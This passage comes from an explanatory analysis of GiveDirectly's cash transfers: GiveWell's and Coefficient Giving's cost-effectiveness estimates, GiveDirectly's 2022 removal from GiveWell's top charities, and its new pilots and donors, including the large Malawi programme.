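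Adding spillovers made the largest difference, raising GiveWell's estimate for Rwanda from 1.0x to 1.9x. Counting the reduction in child deaths raised it to 2.2x, and the finding that Rwandan recipients were poorer than the Kenyans in the old model raised it to 2.6x. Accounting for longer-lasting gains brought it to 3.0x, and smaller effects made up the rest of the increase.

Before this, GiveWell had deducted 5 percent because it assumed that cash left neighbours slightly worse off. It had seen preliminary results from Siaya, but these only compared areas that received more cash with areas that received less. The published paper measured more precisely how much money was paid out within two kilometres of each village, and found a far larger effect on neighbours. GiveDirectly pointed out that a working paper with the 2.5 multiplier had been public since 2019.

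GiveWell's bar for most grants was then 10x, so it still rated GiveDirectly only 30 to 40 percent as cost-effective as the last programme it would fund. Cash falls short mainly because health programmes can save lives very cheaply. In the Rwandan example, $1 million of cash prevents the deaths of about five young children. GiveWell estimates that its top charities save a life for $3,000 to $5,500, so the same money would save at least 180 people. Even if GiveWell fully accepted the Kenyan mortality result, its estimate for Kenya would rise only from 2.6x to 2.9x.

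GiveWell argues that people with cash often can't or don't buy nets and pills themselves, however good value these are. Only 5 to 9 percent of the pharmacies in the surveys it reviewed stocked treated bednets. Providing free chlorine where people collect water, together with a local promoter, can raise the share of households using it from under 10 percent to about 60 percent. GiveWell also repeats its 2012 argument about the benefit to neighbours.

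### How far could the estimate move?

GiveWell's range for Rwanda is 2.0x to 4.1x, and it expects the true value to fall within that range about half the time. Much of the uncertainty is about how far to trust the Siaya trial.

GiveWell's estimate for GiveDirectly would rise to about 4–6x across the five countries if it took the spillover estimates at face value. It would also reach that range if GiveWell instead accepted the unpublished finding that recipients' gains had barely faded after five to seven years, with Rwanda at 4.8x and Malawi at 5.5x. GiveWell says it would probably revise its estimate upwards if the long-run result passes peer review.

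It does not report what happens if both results hold, but its figures imply roughly 8x in Rwanda, because the model sets neighbours' gains as a share of recipients' gains and so the two changes compound. That is probably too high, since the same follow-up suggests that neighbours' gains fade faster than recipients' do. But the gap between cash and the funding bar is no longer large compared with the uncertainty. GiveDirectly's 3–4x is between half and two-thirds of GiveWell's 2026 bar of 6x.

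Cash would also compare better if GiveWell placed more moral weight on income. In an example from GiveWell (2025), doubling that weight would move a programme that raises incomes from 6x to 12x. A life-saving programme would move only from 10x to 12x, because only part of its benefit comes from healthier children earning more as adults. Cash in Rwanda would then be a little over half as good as that life-saving programme, compared with a third under the standard weights. The example leaves the benchmark unchanged, but this does not affect how the two programmes compare.

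When GiveWell assesses programmes that mainly raise incomes, it now treats saving a life as worth about 50 doublings of a person's yearly income, down from about 100. GiveWell explained in September 2025 that it made the change because some donors, staff and recipients put more value on income.

GiveWell's comparison may also overrate cash. It credits GiveDirectly with spillovers, but a child who survives malaria and earns more as an adult will also spend money in local shops. When a reader raised this after the new estimate came out, GiveWell answered that it expected smaller spillovers from health programmes. Cash reaches whole villages at once, it said, while the extra earnings from better health are small and scattered. That is plausible, but GiveWell called it an intuition that it still had to investigate. If spillovers were left out for all programmes, the Rwanda estimate would fall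 to about 2.1x.

None of this had changed the official figure by May 2026, when GiveWell's *GiveDirectly — Pilots of Cash Transfer Program Variations, November 2025* (2026) still put the standard programme at 3–4x.

### Open Philanthropy's bar

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a grantmaker that grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures. Its unit for global health grants is the value of giving one dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. A grant rated 1,000x does as much good per dollar as giving that person $1,000. A health programme earns that rating if it saves a year of healthy life for $100. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, as GiveWell's logarithmic treatment of income implies, a dollar given to someone living on $500 a year scores 100x.

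Converting between GiveWell's scale and Coefficient Giving's takes some judgement. For Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025), researchers from both organisations assessed a sample of each other's grants. They nearly agreed about GiveWell's grants, but Coefficient Giving rated its own, many of them for research or policy work, about three times as highly as GiveWell did. Coefficient Giving gave both organisations' ratings equal weight and chose a conversion factor of 1.6. It also values health 25 percent more highly than GiveWell does, relative to income. Together these adjustments make 9x on GiveWell's scale equal to roughly 2,000x on Coefficient Giving's.

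Coefficient Giving halved its funding bar from about 2,000x at the end of 2025 to 1,000x in July 2026, mainly because it expected much more money for global health in the coming years (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). It equates the new bar to about 4.5x on GiveWell's scale.

GiveDirectly falls just short, at 3–4x. The true gap is somewhat wider, because the conversion assumes that 77 percent of a programme's benefits come from health, whereas most of cash's benefits come from income.

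### Counting wellbeing instead

Both yardsticks value money by what it adds to people's consumption. The Happier Lives Institute, a research group, prefers to ask people how satisfied they are with their lives. Its *Estimating moral weights* (2020) showed how such surveys could be used to estimate how much one outcome is worth relative to another, though the institute called its first estimate preliminary. The usual unit is the WELLBY, one extra point of life satisfaction on a ten-point scale for one person for one year.

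The choice of unit matters most for programmes like StrongMinds, which treats depression in Africa with group therapy. Therapy may greatly improve how people feel without raising their consumption much. In 2022 the Institute estimated that StrongMinds did about nine times as much good per dollar as GiveDirectly. GiveWell reviewed the evidence in 2023 and estimated a little over two times as much. Much of the dispute was about how much a woman's recovery helps her family, and how well trial results carry over to a large programme. The Institute lowered its estimate to just under four times later in 2023, then raised it to about five in 2024.

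GiveWell (2025) also compared StrongMinds with bednets in WELLBYs, the Institute's preferred unit. It estimated that $1,000 produces 17 WELLBYs through StrongMinds and 70 through nets. On GiveWell's figures, therapy may therefore be more cost-effective than cash but much less cost-effective than nets.

The figure for nets depends on how many points on the satisfaction scale a child gains by not dying. This cannot be determined from satisfaction surveys alone, because it requires a judgement about how low on the scale a life can fall before it stops being worth living. A higher cut-off makes saving lives look less valuable and therapy look better by comparison.

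Wellbeing surveys could still raise the estimate for cash. Several trials found that GiveDirectly's transfers improved recipients' mental health, but GiveWell gives little separate credit for this. It assumes that when people in its surveys said how much they valued money, they were already considering the relief it would bring. GiveWell admits that this assumption is speculative. If the assumption is wrong, the 3.3x estimate is too low.

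## Why did GiveWell stop recommending GiveDirectly, and who funds it now?

GiveWell took GiveDirectly off its list of top charities in August 2022 because it now required every charity on the list to meet the standard it used for its own grants. It had believed for years that its other recommendations did more good per dollar, and its opinion of GiveDirectly had not worsened.

### From first place to removal

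GiveDirectly rose from second place in GiveWell's rankings in 2012 to first in 2013, helped by GiveWell temporarily dropping its recommendation of the Against Malaria Foundation because that charity had so much unspent money. GiveWell still recommended GiveDirectly in its November 2017 review, calling it an outstanding opportunity for donors and estimating that it could use more than $200 million in additional funding over the following two years.

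This was a little odd, since GiveWell was by then sending the money it controlled to other charities. In October 2021 a commenter on a GiveWell announcement, *We’re discontinuing the standout charity designation*, asked why the list should include an option ten times worse than the others. GiveWell agreed that GiveDirectly was its least cost-effective top charity and said it prioritized the others. In May 2022 Pablo, an editor of the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, recorded the order of top charities there, with GiveDirectly last.

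GiveWell's August 2022 announcement, *Changes to our top charity criteria, and a new giving option*, added four requirements. GiveWell must have supported the programme for at least a year, with one grant of $10 million or several totalling $20 million. The programme must be very likely to have a substantial effect, which excludes long shots with enormous potential. The case for funding it must rest on its direct benefits, not on what GiveWell might learn. Finally, it must have unfunded work that clears GiveWell's bar, then ten times the benchmark.

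GiveDirectly failed the last test. It pointed out that the bar had been 6x and 8x at other times in 2021 and 2022, but its standard programme was still the benchmark, so it would have failed at any bar GiveWell was likely to set. GiveWell removed four deworming programmes from the list on the same day because, although it still thought them good value on average, it doubted that they were likely enough to work. Press coverage, including Green (2022) at Devex, an aid news site, focused mostly on the deworming programmes. The four remaining programmes provide malaria pills, bednets, vitamin A and cash incentives for childhood vaccination.

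GiveDirectly remained eligible for grants after GiveWell stopped recommending it. GiveWell opened a new fund for programmes outside its list, and by 2025 such programmes received $309 million of its grants. But GiveDirectly lost the recommendation and the donations that GiveWell had been collecting on its behalf. That probably mattered, because the list is often the first thing people see when they discover GiveWell.

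### GiveDirectly's reply

GiveDirectly's *Why giving directly still means giving well* (2022) says GiveWell's other charities deserve funding, but disagrees with GiveWell about who should decide what poor people need. GiveWell applies a single set of moral weights to millions of people. GiveDirectly would rather let each recipient decide, though it admits that this may be somewhat less efficient.

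Taking recipients' values seriously doesn't necessarily favour cash. GiveWell's surveys of poor people made health programmes look better. GiveDirectly can answer that you can't learn much about any one family from an average. But a family with cash still can't buy a malaria programme for its village, so it has a narrower choice than GiveWell does.

GiveDirectly also argues that GiveWell's list offers no guidance for most aid and charity money. GiveWell directed about $500 million in 2021 and set its bar to suit that amount, while governments were spending $178 billion a year on aid and Americans were giving $484 billion to charity. At worst, readers of the list may infer that the rest of this money can't do much good. Cash transfers could absorb far more than $500 million, because nearly a billion people were living in extreme poverty.

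This criticism is fair if the list is meant as advice to a government, but much weaker if it is meant for somebody with $1,000 to give, who can still choose the malaria programme. GiveWell's method also accounts for scale to some extent, because GiveWell lowers its bar when it expects more money. But even in 2025, when GiveWell generally considered anything above 8x, GiveDirectly was only at 3–4x.

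### The Good Ventures grants

Good Ventures gave GiveDirectly far more than its first $500,000.

| Date | Amount |
|---|---|
| December 2012 | $500,000 |
| December 2014 | $5 million |
| June 2015 | $25 million |
| January 2016 | $9.75 million |
| January 2017 | $2.5 million |
| December 2018 | $2.5 million |
| December 2019 | $2.5 million |

A further $500,000 brings the total to at least $48 million. About $18 million of that arrived after 2015, which seems to contradict GiveDirectly's statement that GiveWell "has not directed marginal funding to GiveDirectly since 2015".

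Most of the difference comes from the word "marginal", which refers to money that GiveWell sends wherever it thinks the next dollar will do the most good. GiveWell made the same statement but with an exception for "incentive grants", which reward charities for earning a place on the list. GiveDirectly left out that exception. The run of identical $2.5 million grants fits the description of incentive grants. The $9.75 million is probably due to timing. GiveWell usually publishes its recommendations in November, so a payment in January 2016 most likely followed from a decision in 2015.

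Of the $25 million grant, between $16 million and $19 million was for transfers and for partnerships with other aid funders, and the remaining $6 million to $9 million was for fundraising. The hope was to make cash the "standard of comparison" for aid.

By late 2017 GiveDirectly had signed only one partnership, a $4 million project in Rwanda, and had an outline agreement under which it and a partner might each spend up to $15 million more. GiveWell had seen no compelling evidence that GiveDirectly had changed how other funders behaved, though it had not looked closely.

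In 2016 and 2017 GiveDirectly was also raising money for its long-term basic income study, and by August 2017 it had $26.6 million of the $30 million it needed. Some donors switched from the lump sums to the study, and the lump-sum programme fell well short of its planned growth. Both GiveDirectly and GiveWell thought the lump sums did more direct good per dollar. GiveWell could not tell whether those donors would have kept funding the lump sums without the study.

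The evidence of influence is better for later years. Ganguly, Kanjo and colleagues (2020), all GiveDirectly staff, wrote a report for the Malawi office of USAID, the American aid agency, on what grants to households could do for nutrition, youth employment and emergency relief. USAID endorsed cash as a tool of development policy in 2024. But the American government cut foreign aid and dismantled the agency the following year, so the endorsement had little time to affect what USAID funded.

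GiveDirectly has therefore perhaps half succeeded in making cash a benchmark for other aid programmes. Researchers now test other programmes against cash, and in early 2025 GiveWell credited GiveDirectly with starting a wider conversation about aid effectiveness. There is much less evidence that large funders use these comparisons to decide what to fund, and the one that came closest to doing so no longer exists.

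### GiveWell pays for new versions of cash

After the 2024 re-evaluation, GiveWell thought a modified programme might clear its bar, and in March 2025 it gave GiveDirectly $89,347 to look for one. GiveWell's *GiveDirectly — Scoping Grant for New Program Variations (March 2025)* explains why this could be difficult. A dollar is worth more to the very poorest people, but they may have to spend it on food instead of investing it. They also tend to live far from markets, which probably means smaller gains for their neighbours.

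GiveDirectly then proposed four ideas, and in November 2025 GiveWell recommended about $4.6 million to test three of them. Each has to reach 6x, GiveWell's bar for programmes that mainly raise incomes.

| | Malawi | Mozambique | Uganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | $1.9 million | $1.5 million | $1.2 million |
| What is new | Cash for businesses before households get theirs | Cash for young adults in very poor villages | Cash for households near a new footbridge |
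| Payment | $500 or $1,000 | $550 | $644 |
| GiveWell's estimate | 6x | 5x | 4x |
| GiveDirectly's estimate | 8x | 8x | 6x |
| Chance of more GiveWell funding | 57% | 36% | 20% |

The Malawian pilot is meant to increase the multiplier. If a shopkeeper can stock up before thousands of customers receive money, more of the spending should turn into extra goods and less into higher prices. GiveWell planned for about 1,850 businesses to get grants. Researchers will randomly assign 6,400 businesses to three groups and track their profits and how many firms open and close. If eligibility checks run late and households get their money at the same time as the shops, the pilot won't test whether paying shops first increases the multiplier.

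GiveDirectly is working in Lalaua, a district in Mozambique where people live on about $1.04 a day. It uses satellite images and survey data to find the poorest villages, then pays everyone aged 18 to 35 because it expects young adults to invest more. At least one older head of household also gets a transfer, so that no family goes without. GiveDirectly will survey at least 700 of the roughly 2,000 recipients before the payment and again three months later.

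That will show how people spend the money, but not much about whether the design is better. There is no control group, so the effects of a good harvest could be mistaken for effects of the programme. Three months is also very early, because spending in most of the trials rose sharply and then faded.

In the Ugandan pilot, GiveDirectly pays 1,216 households when Fika, a charity formerly called Bridges to Prosperity, finishes a footbridge near their villages. The bridge should give them access to customers and jobs, and the cash should let them take advantage of that access. GiveDirectly will compare the results with Fika's older data on bridges without cash. GiveWell sees only a 25 percent chance that good results would persuade it to fund the programme, compared with 60 percent in Malawi and 40 percent in Mozambique. The forecasts in the table are slightly lower because they include the chance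 that a pilot fails altogether.

GiveDirectly told readers of the Effective Altruism Forum that it and GiveWell both believed the new versions could do two to three times as much good per dollar as the standard programme. GiveWell's estimates suggest a smaller improvement. They are 4x to 6x for the new versions and 3–4x for standard cash, which implies anything from no improvement to a doubling. GiveDirectly's own estimates are closer to its claim.

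None of the estimates is above the bar, so GiveWell justified the grant mainly by the chance of finding something it could later fund on a large scale. It valued that chance at 12x, after deducting a third because GiveDirectly might have run the pilots anyway. This seems a reasonable gamble for $4.6 million, especially since GiveDirectly can expand quickly. But even if a pilot leads to more funding, the amount may be small. In March 2025 GiveWell estimated a 33 percent chance that it would give GiveDirectly at least $10 million by the end of 2027, and a 10 percent chance that GiveDirectly would become a top charity again by then.

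### The Malawi programme

The Malawian businesses are part of a much larger experiment, which GiveDirectly describes as the largest unconditional cash programme ever in a low-income country. It began in Khongoni, near the capital, Lilongwe, where GiveDirectly paid every adult $550 from 2023. The payments roughly doubled the size of the local economy for a year. Prices rose about 1 percent more than in surrounding areas, and the difference had disappeared after five months.

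GiveDirectly's *Can cash accelerate the end of extreme poverty?* (2025) also reports that the share of adults living above the international poverty line of $3 a day rose from 36 percent to about 79 percent within a year. This estimate is shaky, partly because it compares people before and after the payment, since the control villages received their own money after six to eight months. Without the estimated value of things like roofs and mattresses, the later figure is 65 percent. GiveDirectly had earlier put the starting figure at 18 percent and now thinks it was between 18 and 36 percent.

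The next stage, in the southern district of Chiradzulu, should produce much better evidence. GiveWell's *University of Oxford — Support for GiveDirectly General Equilibrium RCT in Malawi* (2025) describes a plan to pay $550 each to 110,000 adults, about half the district's population. Researchers randomly choose which villages and larger areas receive money, to measure effects that spread beyond a single village. They also tell some traders in advance that the cash is coming, to see whether this keeps prices down.

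The trial bears directly on GiveWell's doubts about the multiplier of 2.5 found in Siaya. Chiradzulu is poorer than Siaya and trades less with other places, and nearly everyone there receives cash. The cash equals about 85 percent of the area's annual output. That share is about five times as large as in Kenya by GiveDirectly's estimate, and about ten times by GiveWell's.

GiveWell contributed $491,700 towards research costs of about $1.8 million. Most of the rest comes from a British government fellowship held by Dennis Egger, who also led the Siaya study. GiveWell worried that Egger's new research centre at Oxford would benefit from staying on good terms with GiveDirectly. It therefore insisted on approving the analysis plan before releasing any money, and required the researchers to publish their data and code and to keep GiveDirectly's employees off the team. It also expects to pay someone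 to check the results.

GiveWell gave a 20 percent chance that the Malawian multiplier would exceed 2.5, and a 33 percent chance that its estimate for GiveDirectly would rise above 4x by May 2029.

The programme has since grown a good deal. In October 2025 GiveDirectly was aiming for 185,000 people by early 2027. By July 2026 it was working in two districts and expected to enrol about 120,000 households by the end of the year, according to *We know cash transfers improve lives. Can they transform entire economies?* (GiveDirectly, 2026). Two months later, *The World's Largest Unconditional Cash Transfer Is Building an Economy* (Knight, 2026) put the programme at $198 million for up to 230,000 adults, or roughly $700 each.

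Those transfers would come to about $161 million, leaving $37 million for delivery and other costs. The larger payment may reflect GiveDirectly's tests of $750 and $1,000 transfers alongside the original $550. In the village of Kamala, residents have bought the area's first refrigerator to sell chilled water and opened a makeshift cinema that charges 12 cents. The trial is needed to show whether businesses like these add to the local economy or mostly take customers from one another.

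### Who pays now

Most of the money for Malawi comes from the founders of Canva, an Australian design software company. The Canva Foundation's $100 million commitment in October 2025 was the largest single gift GiveDirectly had received. *Malawi Cash Transfers* (Diarra 2026) put the founders' total for the country at $150 million by July 2026.

If all of that counts towards the $198 million, other donors need to give about $48 million. The gap is larger if some of the money paid for the earlier work in Khongoni, which seems likely. GiveDirectly is asking for more donations so it can expand to new districts faster.

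GiveWell is a minor funder by comparison. Its $4.6 million for the pilots equals about 3 percent of the $146 million that GiveDirectly delivered worldwide in 2025. The Canva commitment equals about two-thirds of that year's deliveries, although GiveDirectly will spend it over a longer period. Depending so heavily on one family of donors is risky because they could lose interest.

GiveDirectly is now preparing for donors who may be richer still. The AI company Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, and the company matches its employees' gifts of stock. But many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and nobody knows how much of the money will go to fighting global poverty (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises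 hopes for a charitable windfall*, Associated Press).

A large increase in funding would strengthen the argument GiveDirectly made in 2022, because the best health programmes can use only a limited amount of money. If Coefficient Giving lowered its cost-effectiveness bar by roughly another quarter, standard cash transfers might meet it.

GiveDirectly has spent months working out what would stop it from growing quickly. One obstacle it found was the supply of phones for recipients who lack them, at about $15 each. This year it raised money to build a supply chain that can deliver many more phones. Nick Allardice, its chief executive, told Pollard that he felt "cautious optimism" about the donations but didn't know what would happen.
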